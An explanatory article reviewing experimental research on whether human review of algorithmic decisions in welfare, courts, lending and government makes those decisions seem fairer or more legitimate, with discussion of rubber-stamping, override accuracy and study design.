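# Human review and the perceived legitimacy of algorithmic decisions

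## What counts as human review, and what is perceived legitimacy?

Human review of algorithmic decisions means having a person examine an algorithm's output on an individual case, either before the output takes effect or on appeal. Welfare agencies, banks, employers and courts use algorithms to score applicants and recommend outcomes, and they often have a person review the output or give final approval. They do this to catch errors, sometimes because the law requires it, and in the hope that the people concerned will accept the result more readily. Such acceptance is tied to perceived legitimacy, the belief that a decision is proper and that one ought to accept it. A reviewer could strengthen this belief without making the decision more deserving of acceptance, or the reverse.

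### One refusal, four procedures

*TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, gives a conflict between income records and the income an applicant declared as an example of a case that automated welfare systems should pass to a person. Suppose a woman applies for housing benefit and declares one job. The payroll database still lists a second job, which she left two months ago, and the combined earnings put her over the limit. The agency's algorithm recommends refusal. The agency could then proceed in one of four ways.

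- Full automation: software sends the refusal letter, and no employee sees the file.
- Sign-off: the letter goes out only after a caseworker signs it. The caseworker may decline, but has two hundred cases to clear that day and a screen that shows little beyond the recommendation.
- Case analysis: a caseworker reads the file, notices the conflict, rings the former employer and forms a view, consulting the algorithm along the way.
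- Appeal: software sends the refusal, and the applicant can then ask for a person to reconsider it.

Sign-off and case analysis are both hybrid procedures, in which the algorithm recommends and a human has the final say. The applicant, here the decision subject, may not be able to tell which was used, since the letter can carry the same caseworker's name either way. Only case analysis was at all likely to find the stale payroll entry.

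Such arrangements are usually called "human in the loop" or "human on the loop", but people use both phrases loosely. According to *Human Agency and Oversight*, a web text on trustworthy AI, European Union guidelines define the first as a capability for human intervention in every decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes a stricter test based on whether the process would produce a decision if the person did nothing. If it would not, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If it would, but the person can stop or change the output, the person is on the loop and works as a switch. By this test, a computer that acts once a human approves has a gate, while one that acts unless a human vetoes within a time limit has a switch, even though the two are adjacent on an older scale of automation levels.

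The hurried signer is fully in the loop by this test. Baum and Laux say explicitly that a mandatory sign-off is a gate however routine it becomes, and that someone who approves everything without judgement is in the loop without overseeing anything. The phrase "human in the loop" therefore does not indicate how good the review is. Appeals are harder to classify. The refusal takes effect by default, so the appeal reviewer's role is corrective, but the correction happens only if the applicant asks for it, and it may come after she has missed her rent. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against judging an appeal system by the number of appeals, because people may not know the procedure exists or may fear that using it will count against them.

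Choosing between gates and switches involves a practical trade-off. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes review of each case as the strongest but slowest form of control, and as prone to rubber-stamping (approval without examining the case) when volume rises. Supervisors who monitor the system from above can handle the volume but notice harm to individuals late. A manager who watches monthly refusal rates might eventually discover the payroll problem, but only after several hundred letters had gone out.

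### Four properties of a reviewer

An organisation that announces that "a human makes the final decision" describes one property of the reviewer. At least three others matter, and they can vary independently.

Discretion is the reviewer's authority to depart from the recommendation. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, defines the corresponding formal power as a right to refuse, modify or replace an output. Reviewers who have this right may not feel free to use it. The EDPS notes that operators may hold back from overriding a system for fear of the consequences if it later proves correct. The formal right can also be missing, as when the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020 and its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

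Scrutiny is the time and independent analysis that a reviewer gives a case, and the independence matters as much as the time. Baum and Laux ask whether the reviewer could have reached the same judgement by independent means, or whether the system's own representations shaped what the reviewer saw. A caseworker who spends twenty minutes studying the algorithm's reasons for refusal may learn only what the algorithm already had, and would learn more from one phone call to the employer.

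The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change, is easy to count but hard to interpret. A rate near zero is equally consistent with an excellent algorithm and with a reviewer who never opens the file. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* points out that a high rate is not good in itself either.

Whether overrides reduce errors depends on their accuracy. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 100 are wrong. One reviewer overrides 100 recommendations, fixing 80 errors and creating 20 new ones, which leaves 40 wrong decisions. Another overrides 100 at random, fixing about 10 errors and creating about 90, which leaves about 180. Both have an override rate of 10 per cent. A reviewer who approves everything leaves 100 errors, fewer than the second reviewer. In general, overriding yes-or-no recommendations reduces errors only if more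 than half of the overridden recommendations were wrong.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges in a US city who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could overrule it. The judges used this discretion often. They overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain high-risk ones, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). Because a lenient judge may simply tolerate more risk, the researchers measured accuracy by comparing each judge with the algorithm set to release the same share of defendants. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent did better. Most judges made overrides that were no better than random.

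Chouldechova (2022) and co-authors describe a narrower measure than accuracy, which they call corrective overrides. They tested whether hotline staff overrode a child-maltreatment screening tool more often when its risk score was wrong, using a glitch that had caused the tool to show misestimated scores. A reviewer who is at all useful as a safeguard should show that pattern.

### Legitimacy, fairness and trust

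*Critical Responsiveness (2025)*, a philosophical essay, distinguishes two questions about legitimacy: why people put up with others' power over them, and whether they should. Perceived legitimacy concerns the first question and normative legitimacy the second.

The descriptive tradition goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, for whom a regime is legitimate when its participants hold certain beliefs about it, whether from tradition, faith in a leader or trust in its legality (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Political Legitimacy*, 2010). Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, separated three grounds for legitimacy: self-interest, moral approval, and the sense that an arrangement is comprehensible or taken for granted. A human signature might make a decision seem legitimate on the last ground alone, because people expect official letters to have one. The social psychologist Tyler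 (2006), in *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation*, writes that people who see an authority as legitimate feel obliged to defer to it and do so voluntarily.

These differences also appear in how studies measure legitimacy. Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, showed people descriptions of government decisions and asked how far they agreed that "This decision is legitimate", on a slider from −100 to +100. Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, used answers from 23,151 people in 18 African countries about their willingness to obey the police, the courts and the tax department. They treated actual compliance as a consequence of this sense of obligation, not as part of it, and people who rate a decision as legitimate may still not comply with it.

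Procedural fairness is the fairness of how a decision is made, as distinct from the fairness of its outcome. Tyler's *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* divides people's judgements of it into the quality of the decision-making (whether they had a say and the decider was neutral) and the quality of their treatment (whether they were respected and the decider's motives were honest). Researchers ask people either to rate a procedure's fairness directly or to answer questions about components like these. The ratings do not always measure the same thing. In *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021) reviewed 39 empirical studies and found that some computer scientists took "procedural fairness" to mean only whether an algorithm used acceptable input data, while social scientists usually included matters such as consistency and the chance to have a decision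 revoked.

Trust is a judgement about the decider more than about the procedure. Surveys measure it by whether people think an authority is competent and well-intentioned. Levi and colleagues model trustworthiness and procedural justice as separate causes of legitimacy. That separation is useful here because the benefit applicant might trust the agency's staff and still think it unfair that none of them read her file.

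None of these measures shows whether a decision is justified. Levi and colleagues state that legitimacy, as they define it, implies only that people acquiesce in the exercise of power, and that governments have often won support for morally dubious practices. Conversely, Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that even a perfectly benevolent AI system could face a legitimacy crisis if the public did not recognise its authority.

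The political theorist David Beetham objected to Weber's version. He argued that power over people is legitimate "because it can be justified in terms of their beliefs", not because they believe in it (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Suppose the applicant accepts her refusal because she believes that a caseworker weighed her circumstances, when in fact the caseworker clicked through in four seconds. A survey would correctly record that she accepts the refusal, but by her own standards it lacks the justification she thinks it has.

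### Why a fair process might win acceptance

The idea that a human reviewer could make a refusal easier to accept comes from procedural justice research, which began with courts and police. In *Obeying the Law in America* (2001), Tyler describes interviews with people who appeared in Chicago's traffic court when judges routinely dismissed minor cases for anyone who turned up. The defendants paid nothing and kept a clean record, but they were angry because they had wanted to present their evidence and get a ruling. Tyler's explanation is that fair treatment makes people feel obligated and see a decision as closer to their own moral values, so they accept even unfavourable decisions more willingly. Four things matter most when people judge fairness: a chance to give input, neutrality, respect, and signs that the authority was honest and considered their needs.

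Not everyone agrees that process matters more than outcome. Waldman and Martin cite several studies of judicial legitimacy in which people who disagreed with a court's decisions tended to think the court less legitimate. The traffic-court defendants had appeared before a judge, whereas an applicant who never meets her reviewer has no chance to speak and is shown no particular respect. Tyler's findings therefore may not apply when all she sees of the review is a signature on a letter.

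### How to read the experiments

Most of the evidence on how people see human review comes from two kinds of survey experiment. In a vignette experiment, people rate short descriptions whose details the researcher varies at random. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) explains that the method is popular partly because it lets researchers study situations that would be complicated or unethical to stage. For example, researchers can ask people about a decision to cut off someone's benefits without cutting off a real person's benefits.

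Waldman and Martin's design is typical. In one of their vignettes, a computer program decides which health services a patient receives, the program has wrongly denied care in 10 per cent of cases, and the organisation hires a professional to oversee the decision. The type of decision, the source of the data, the error rate and the form of oversight all varied, which gives 150 possible versions of the algorithmic vignette. Each of 294 respondents rated 30. Because the details were combined at random, a regression can estimate how much each one changed the ratings. The coefficient for errors was −10.80, so each additional ten percentage points of errors lowered perceived legitimacy by an average of about eleven points on the slider. The drop was uneven, at about 18 points when errors rose from 10 to 20 per cent and about 6 when they rose from 40 to 50 per cent.

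The oversight line, "Hires a professional to oversee the decision", doesn't specify how much discretion the reviewer has, how closely they examine each case, or how accurate they are. A respondent may picture a caseworker who calls the employer, when the agency's caseworker actually has two hundred files to review. The experiment can establish that the sentence changed the rating, but not what kind of reviewer people thought they were rating.

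In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options instead of rating one at a time. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) sets out the usual form. Each option, or profile, is a bundle of attributes, and the researcher draws the level of every attribute at random. Two benefit procedures might differ in who decides, how long the review takes, how often it errs and whether an appeal exists. Each profile scores 1 if the respondent picks it and 0 if not. The most common summary is a difference in averages:

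effect of human review = share of profiles chosen when they include it − share chosen when they do not

If people picked 58 per cent of the procedures with human review and 46 per cent of those without, the effect would be 12 percentage points, averaged over the mix of other attributes the researcher chose. This effect measures relative preference. A respondent who finds both procedures intolerable still has to choose one, so the effect can be large even if nobody accepts either.

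In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) tested whether such answers match what people do. They compared survey choices about hypothetical immigrants with the results of real votes that some Swiss municipalities had held on individual immigrants' naturalisation. The survey design that showed two immigrants side by side matched the votes best. They report that its estimates were on average within 2 percentage points of the real effects.

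That is encouraging for surveys that ask citizens to judge a procedure from outside. It is weaker support for conclusions about the people subject to a decision, because the Swiss voters were deciding about others. Waldman and Martin's respondents were American crowdworkers who were also reading about strangers, and Starke and colleagues found that research on perceived fairness came almost exclusively from Western democracies. Neither kind of experiment puts participants through a real refusal or observes whether they then appeal, complain or give up.

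## Does adding a human reviewer make algorithmic decisions seem fairer?

Experiments about governments and courts have tended to find that people rate an algorithm's decision as fairer or more legitimate when a human has a part in it. In experiments about loans, online work and other commercial decisions, adding a reviewer has made little or no difference. Even the results that favour human involvement depend heavily on what the researchers compared the reviewed decision with.

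Researchers can compare a hybrid procedure with full automation to see whether adding a reviewer makes it seem fairer, or with a decision made by people alone to see whether the reviewer closes the human-AI fairness gap. This gap is the amount by which people rate a fully automated procedure as less fair than a human one. A reviewer might make an automated procedure seem fairer and still leave most of the gap.

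### The largest gain

The largest gain comes from Waldman and Martin's vignettes about government decisions. Besides the 294 people who rated decisions by a computer program, they asked another 305 to rate the same decisions made by "a group of individuals", on the same slider from −100 to +100. The vignettes about the program ended with one of three sentences:

- Oversight: the organisation hires a privacy professional to oversee the decision.
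- Notice: the organisation notifies citizens that a computer program makes the decision.
- Neither: the organisation does not notify citizens or provide oversight.

| Procedure | Mean legitimacy |
|---|---|
| Program, with human oversight | 8.94 |
| Program, with notice only | −3.86 |
| Human decision | −8.72 |
| Program, with neither | −26.39 |

Only oversight averaged above zero, though its score of 8.94 is still close to neutral on a scale that runs to 100. With the other vignette details held constant, oversight scored 11.08 points higher than notice, and "neither" scored 23.02 points lower than notice.

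The gain varied considerably with the type of decision. In a pre-test, 400 other people rated how critical each decision was in someone's life, a rough measure of its importance.

| Decision | Importance in pre-test | Gain from oversight over notice |
|---|---|---|
| Which potholes to fix | −8.0 | 2.34 (not significant) |
| School funding | 42.3 | 8.68 |
| Police patrols | 42.4 | 16.77 |
| Health services | 66.9 | 12.72 |
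| Parole | 66.2 | 18.98 |

Waldman and Martin had predicted that the gain would instead shrink as decisions became more important. Importance doesn't fully explain the order of the gains, though. School funding and police patrols had almost the same importance rating, yet the gain for patrols was about twice as large. The two biggest gains were for policing and parole, where the state can use force or keep someone locked up. Five decisions are too few to tell whether respondents were reacting to these powers or to importance in general.

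When the program came only with notice, respondents rated the more important decisions as less legitimate than pothole repairs. When it came with oversight, the type of decision no longer had a statistically significant effect. Adding a reviewer seems mainly to have restored the legitimacy lost by automating important decisions. That would explain why pothole repairs gained so little, since automating them had hardly reduced their legitimacy.

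Respondents also rated the overseen program nearly 18 points higher on average than the human decision-makers. This doesn't show that people generally prefer an overseen program to human officials, because the humans in these vignettes had no overseer and respondents marked them down more than the program for the same faults. Each additional ten percentage points of errors lowered the humans' rating by 14.84 points and the program's by 10.80. Relying on data from people's online browsing lowered the humans' rating by 22.76 points and the program's by 8.33.

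Those faults were common. Error rates averaged about 30 per cent, and about half the vignettes mentioned browsing data. A rough estimate from the published coefficients is that, with data gathered for the purpose and an error rate of only 10 per cent, the overseen program would score about 35 and the humans about 32. Most of the program's advantage therefore comes from vignettes in which the decision-maker performs badly.

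### How much comes from the comparison text?

Oversight scores 35.33 points above neither, but this large difference can't all be attributed to the single sentence about a reviewer. Notice, which mentions no reviewer, scores 22.53 points above neither, or 64 per cent of the difference.

The "neither" wording in the vignette explicitly tells respondents that the organisation runs the program unchecked and doesn't tell anyone about it. A real refusal letter would leave the subject out, so someone who received it might assume that an official had looked at the file. Some of the 35 points therefore probably come from respondents reacting badly to the explicit denial rather than valuing the reviewer.

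Notice is a better baseline, but it isn't neutral either, because the notice and oversight sentences each mention only their own subject. If respondents like being told that a computer decides, the 12.80-point difference between the two understates what a reviewer would add to a vignette that mentioned neither subject. If they dislike being told, the difference overstates it. Waldman and Martin did not include a vignette that omitted both, so their data cannot show which is true. The reviewer added at least 13 points if notice did no harm, and at most 35 if the denial gave no benefit.

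The order of the sentences may also have favoured the reviewer. Each vignette first states that, "upon review", between 10 and 50 per cent of the decisions were wrong. The sentence about oversight comes next, so respondents could easily read the hiring of a professional as the organisation's response to the errors. In the notice version, the organisation's only visible response is to tell people that a computer makes the decisions, which very likely makes the reviewer look better by comparison.

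Respondents don't seem to have thought much about who the reviewer was. An example in the body of the paper describes the reviewer as "a professional", but the paper's list of wordings and its appendix both say "a privacy professional". A privacy specialist has no obvious competence to judge whether a prisoner will reoffend, yet the gain was largest for parole. Perhaps people were responding to somebody being in charge. Waldman and Martin similarly suggest that a human in the loop may reassure people that someone is checking the results.

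Repetition may also have affected the ratings. Each respondent read 30 vignettes, so each of the three sentences came up about ten times. Attentive respondents would have noticed that some organisations hired an overseer and others refused to, and could have rated them accordingly. A person who receives only one decision can't make that comparison.

The same researchers ran a set of surveys that was a near-replication, and the gain disappeared. Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, studied decisions by companies: which advertisements or songs a person is shown, whether a platform removes a video, who gets hired and which insurance claims are paid. They used the same online labour market, slider and statement about legitimacy. Their oversight sentence was nearly identical, saying that the organisation "hired a professional to oversee the automated decision".

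In a survey of 520 people, decisions with oversight scored 6.49 points lower than decisions with notice. In three other surveys, the differences were −2.78, 0.28 and −0.44, and none was statistically significant. The offer of an appeal raised ratings by 4.54 points in the survey of 520, so respondents were not ignoring the sentences about governance.

The rating scale and the way the researchers recruited people cannot explain the change from a gain of 11 points to a loss or no effect. Three differences remain. These vignettes described companies instead of government bodies. They did not state an error rate, so the professional had no known errors to deal with. And none of them said outright that there was no oversight, so nothing made its presence stand out. Some of the surveys told people that the decision had rested partly on race or on the day of the week, but even these known problems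 did not bring the gain back. In those cases, respondents may reasonably have wondered what the professional was overseeing.

### Is a reviewed decision as acceptable as a human one?

Comparing a hybrid procedure with full automation is a lenient test of its perceived fairness. A stricter test is whether people accept a hybrid decision as readily as one that humans make alone.

Starke and Lünich, in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, tested this question with 572 members of a German online panel, using the European Union's annual budget as the example decision. Each person read one text of about 250 words and saw the same chart of how the money was divided. Only the text's closing paragraph varied. It said that EU politicians made the decision alone, that an AI system made it alone, or that the system suggested a budget that the politicians then passed. Respondents rated the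 result on five-point scales, and the table shows how far ratings for the two procedures involving AI differed from ratings for politicians alone.

| What respondents rated | AI alone | AI and politicians | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate | −0.35 | −0.07 | 80% |
| Whether they accepted the decision | −0.35 | +0.03 | All of it |
| Whether the budget would achieve its goals | −0.22 | −0.08 | 63% |
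| Whether citizens could take part and be heard | −0.49 | −0.26 | 47% |

The hybrid scored significantly higher than AI alone on the fairness of the process and on acceptance, and did not differ significantly from politicians alone on either. The hybrid and the politicians may still differ, because the published figures are compatible with the hybrid scoring up to about a quarter of a point lower on fairness. The hybrid's advantage over AI alone on the budget's goals was not statistically significant.

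The last row is an exception to the general picture. Respondents thought citizens had less say under the hybrid procedure than under politicians alone, and the difference was significant. The same elected politicians had the same power to decide in both, but adding an algorithm seems to have made the process feel more remote. This matters because Tyler found that having a say is one of the things people look for in a fair procedure.

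Starke and Lünich also asked people how automated each process was. Politicians alone averaged 2.11 out of 5, the hybrid 4.16 and AI alone 4.52. People rated the hybrid about as fair as politicians alone, even though they saw it as nearly as automated as AI alone.

These results are limited evidence about ordinary case review, because a budget affects everyone rather than settling one person's case, and caseworkers have no electoral mandate. Involving politicians also only raised ratings of the AI's budget to the level of a human procedure that people did not much like. Across all three groups, the process averaged 2.76 out of 5 for fairness and only 1.66 for citizens' chance to take part.

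Legal decisions are closer to the usual case, because a judge rules on a particular person. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) ran an online experiment in which 264 people judged the fairness of a legal decision after learning whether a human, an AI or both together had made it. Participants rated AI judges as significantly less fair than human judges, both in how they reached the decision and in how they treated the person concerned. They rated hybrid decisions about the same as human ones.

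This is the most recent of these experiments, and it agrees with the EU result in a different field. However, its sample is small for showing that two procedures are equal. If the 264 people were split evenly, about 88 read each version, which gives only about a 50% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups. The experiment is good evidence that a human judge's involvement helps, but it could easily have missed a modest remaining preference for a judge who works without AI.

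### Experiments in which the reviewer made no difference

None of the respondents so far believed that a decision concerned them personally. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, gave their participants more reason to believe this. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and told them that the company was testing an algorithm for awarding its "Masters" qualification. Workers want this qualification because it gives access to tasks that often pay more.

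Participants first read how the algorithm worked. Some read that it made the final decision, and others that staff then considered its decision case by case. They had to answer quiz questions about the description correctly before they could continue, so inattention is unlikely to explain the results. They then submitted their worker ID and learned whether they had passed. The researchers had assigned passes and fails at random, as they explained to participants at the end.

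Among the 579 people in the analysis, staff review raised perceived fairness by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.31, so the data are consistent with a small benefit or a slight harm. Participants' own failure lowered perceived fairness by 1.04 points, more than ten times the estimated effect of staff review. Learning that the algorithm made more errors for some demographic groups than for others lowered it by 0.40. All the features of how the algorithm was built and used, including who designed it and how open the company was about it, together explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in ratings.

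Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found even less. They asked 267 people to read about Kim, a bank customer whose loan application had been rejected. They varied whether the process included human oversight, whether Kim received an explanation, whether she could appeal, and whether the loan was for a home or a holiday. Participants answered seven questions about procedural fairness, such as whether the process was consistent, unbiased and open to correction.

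Oversight had no detectable effect (p = 0.95). The published statistics imply a difference of around 0.01 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.25 standard deviations. The researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Under their assumptions, the data were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one. The same participants gave clearly higher ratings when Kim could appeal, so the questions could register a difference.

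The details of the oversight help explain this. The AI system evaluated every application and issued the decision itself when its confidence was high. A bank employee reviewed the case and made the final decision only when the system's confidence was low. Participants did not learn which route Kim's application had taken, so they could reasonably suppose that nobody had read it. Such a rule might not help the housing-benefit applicant with the stale payroll entry either. A system that relies on the payroll database could put her over the limit with high confidence, and her file would never reach a caseworker.

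Yurrita and colleagues suggest that people may think of a decision-maker as either human or not human, and that participants may have counted the whole process as not human because the AI made the first assessment. Their written comments fit this explanation to some extent. With or without oversight, people asked for more human involvement (75 of the 267 in all), and 13 said that a human should make the final decision in every case. However, the EU respondents rated the hybrid budget as fair even though they saw it as highly automated. If people do divide decision-makers this way, something about a politician's final vote must lead them to count the process as human.

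### What might explain the disagreement

Even where gains appear, they are modest. Dividing each gain by the length of its rating scale allows a rough comparison. For instance, a gain of 12.80 points on a 200-point slider is 6.4 per cent of the scale. The comparison is only rough because people don't use a slider and a five-point scale in the same way.

| Experiment | Decision | The human's part | Gain as share of scale |
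|---|---|---|---|
| Starke and Lünich | EU budget | Politicians pass the AI's proposal | 7% |
| Waldman and Martin | Government services | Professional oversees (compared with notice) | 6% |
| Wang and colleagues | Work qualification | Staff consider each case | 1.5% |
| Yurrita and colleagues | Bank loan | Employee decides low-confidence cases | About 0 |
| Martin and Waldman | Companies' decisions | Professional oversees (compared with notice) | −3% to 0 |

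Sample size does not explain the pattern, because the study with the null result had more people in each group. Wang and colleagues had about 290 people for each version of the final decision, compared with about 190 for each of Starke and Lünich's three procedures. Even the top of the confidence interval for staff review is only about 5 per cent of the scale, which is lower than both positive results in the table.

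The age of the studies doesn't explain much either. Wang and colleagues recruited participants in January and February 2019, and Starke and Lünich did so that April, but their results differed. Seven years later, after AI had become far more familiar, Demir and colleagues found much the same as Starke and Lünich.

The results differ most clearly between public and private decisions. Studies of government services, the EU budget and the courts found gains from human review, while studies of a bank, an online labour market and a range of companies found none. Yurrita and colleagues also cite Nagtegaal (2021), which fits this pattern and found that hybrid procedures could lead public employees to rate decisions about themselves as fairer. One possible reason is that judges and elected politicians hold an office that entitles them to decide, and people object when a machine takes over that role,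 whereas a bank employee who checks a loan has no comparable standing.

This pattern comes from a handful of experiments that differ in many other ways, so it should be treated as a hypothesis. Waldman and Martin's two sets of surveys come closest to testing it, because the sentence about oversight was nearly the same for government and company decisions. But the company vignettes also left out the error rates and the explicit statement that there was no oversight. Adding both would show whether the public setting was responsible.

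When Yurrita and colleagues varied the purpose of Kim's loan, oversight made no more difference to a home loan than to a holiday loan, even though participants considered the home loan more serious. This counts against high stakes as an explanation for the difference between potholes and parole. But the two loans differ much less in seriousness than a road repair and a prison term, so people may still stop caring about a reviewer when a decision is trivial, without caring more and more as the stakes rise.

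Wording also matters, but it can't fully explain the results. An employee who saw only the doubtful cases understandably did poorly, but staff who considered every case did no better with the Mechanical Turk workers. A privacy professional with unspecified duties did well in the government vignettes. None of these experiments varied how closely the reviewer examined a case while keeping everything else the same.

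The studies also differ in whether anyone in particular had lost out. Waldman and Martin's respondents read about error rates across many decisions, and the EU budget did not single out any individual, so both groups were judging a system from the outside. Kim, by contrast, had just been refused a loan, and half of the Mechanical Turk workers believed that they had failed.

In the Mechanical Turk data, the estimated effect of staff review on perceived fairness was 0.42 points lower among people who failed than among people who passed, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Wang and colleagues did not predict this difference, and it could be due to chance. If it is real, adding a reviewer does less to improve perceived fairness among people who get an unfavorable decision, whose acceptance is the hardest to win.

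## Does it matter how much the reviewer does?

Telling people how much a reviewer does affects how fair they think a decision is, but not strongly. In an experiment about police, schools and refugees, participants rated decisions as fairer when an official analysed every case than when the official analysed only some. In larger experiments about courts, a judge's brief review seemed about as fair to participants as a thorough one. Researchers don't appear to have told participants in any published experiment how often reviewers change an algorithm's recommendations.

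### Reviewing every case or only some

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, recruited 1,598 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk and gave each of them one of four procedures to judge:

- Human alone: an official analyses the case in depth and decides.
- Thorough review: an algorithm assesses the case, and the official always carries out an in-depth analysis too before deciding.
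- Occasional review: an algorithm assesses the case, and the decision "will usually be based on the computer algorithm alone". The official does a separate analysis only in some cases, but is free to decide differently in any of them.
- Machine alone: the algorithm decides, and the official cannot override it.

Each participant read about the same procedure in three settings. A police officer decided whether to order body searches of everyone in a small area of a city, a school board decided whether to admit an applicant, and a case manager decided where to settle a refugee. Participants then rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7, without learning how any case turned out.

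| Procedure | Police searches | School admissions | Refugee placement | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough review | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| Occasional review | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Machine alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

Across the three settings, thorough review scored significantly higher than all the other procedures, and the machine alone scored significantly lower than all the others. Occasional review and the human alone did not differ significantly (p = 0.17). Occasional review scored 0.20 points higher than the machine alone, and thorough review scored another 0.36 points higher than occasional review.

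All of these effects are small. Thorough review scored higher than occasional review by 6 per cent of the length of the scale. If someone drew one rating of each at random, thorough review would have the higher rating about 57 times in 100, counting ties as half, compared with 50 if there were no difference. For occasional review against the machine alone, the figure is between 52 and 53. Careless answers may have narrowed the differences. About 18 per cent of the people who started failed an attention check and had to leave, and those who stayed gave every procedure an average rating above the midpoint, even an algorithm that orders body searches and that no officer can stop.

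Occasional review's lead over the machine is also statistically fragile. The main tests treat each participant's three ratings as separate observations, which can make a chance difference look more reliable than it is. When Hermstrüwer and Langenbach averaged each person's ratings, thorough review stayed clearly ahead of everything else, but occasional review's lead over the machine was barely significant on one test (p = 0.046) and not significant on another (p = 0.195). They also calculated that groups of 400 people would have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.27 points or more, even with a lenient threshold for significance, but the lead was only 0.20 points.

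Participants also said how much they would want the procedure used if the decision were about them. Thorough review scored about 0.39 points higher than occasional review, so the preference wasn't limited to decisions about strangers. However, participants were only imagining themselves in the case and hadn't lost anything themselves.

### What the average conceals

The overall scores suggest that occasional review is about as acceptable as leaving the decision to humans (4.84 against 4.89), but these scores are averages of quite different results.

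For police searches, participants rated an officer deciding alone no fairer than the machine, so there was no human-AI fairness gap to close. Occasional human review scored higher than the officer alone. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that distrust of the police, after events such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020, may explain the officer's low rating.

For school admissions, occasional review closed only 0.16 of the 0.45-point gap, about a third, and remained significantly behind the school board working alone (p = 0.004). Refugee placement came closest to the overall pattern, with occasional review closing 0.23 of a 0.29-point gap. A school that relied on the average would conclude that its board could safely stop reading most applications, but the admissions results suggest it could not.

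### Brief review in court

*Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports two experiments in which people saw court proceedings before a machine as less fair than those before a human. Human judges averaged 4.4 out of 7 and AI judges slightly below 4, according to the news site Innovation Origins.

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a reviewing judge would remove this gap. Its two experiments, with 7,651 participants in all, covered sentencing, bail and arbitration. In some versions a human decided, in others an algorithm did, and in others a human considered the algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision.

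*Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2026), the University of Hong Kong's summary of a talk on the project, reports that the researchers also varied how thoroughly the judge worked. The judge carried out either a thorough or a brief review, both in the hybrid court and in the court without an algorithm. People may dislike haste in any judge, so without the ordinary court for comparison, a low rating for a brief hybrid review could reflect the haste alone.

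The hybrid procedure eliminated the gap even when the judge's scrutiny was minimal, and Chen and colleagues describe their participants as insensitive to the intensity of review. The main result held as the project grew. *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a Tinbergen Institute summary from September 2025, covers a single experiment with more than 4,800 observations, in which low involvement already closed the gap completely. However, the gap closed only partly among Black liberals. The researchers also warn of humanwashing, in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

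In both the court experiments and the police and schools experiment, a modest amount of human involvement brought the average rating to about the level of a decision made by humans alone. A more diligent reviewer added a further 0.36 points for the police, schools and refugee officials, but seems to have added little or nothing for judges.

Chance is unlikely to explain this. If the 7,651 participants were spread evenly over the five kinds of court, each kind had about 1,500 ratings, enough for about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. In the earlier experiment, the difference between thorough and occasional review was roughly 0.23 standard deviations and was significant in every overall analysis. What participants read is a more likely explanation.

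### Why diligence counted in one setting and not the other

People who see only one procedure may have nothing to compare it with. Someone who reads that a judge reviewed a file briefly may not know how long judges normally take. This could make people indifferent to how closely a decision is reviewed, but it can't by itself explain why the studies disagree, because both showed each participant a single procedure.

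The police and schools experiment also provides a direct test, because Hermstrüwer and Langenbach analyzed how the ratings changed with the order of the settings. In the first setting participants read, they already rated thorough review 0.45 points higher than occasional review, so people could evidently tell the two procedures apart without seeing an alternative. The difference was slightly above 0.3 points in the second and third settings, although the change could be due to chance.

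However, the descriptions they read gave them a standard for comparison. In the thorough version, the official "always" does an analysis, and in the occasional version, the official "sometimes" does. Readers can tell from this that most files get no human analysis under occasional review, even if they know nothing about other agencies. The word "brief" gives them no such standard, since a simple bail decision might properly take only a few minutes. It is therefore still plausible that participants in the court experiments were indifferent because they had nothing to compare the review with.

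I think the more important difference is what "low involvement" meant. In occasional review, the reviewer fully analyzes some files and does not analyze the rest, so it changes the chance that a person's case gets any human attention. The court experiments instead changed how closely judges looked at a case they reviewed.

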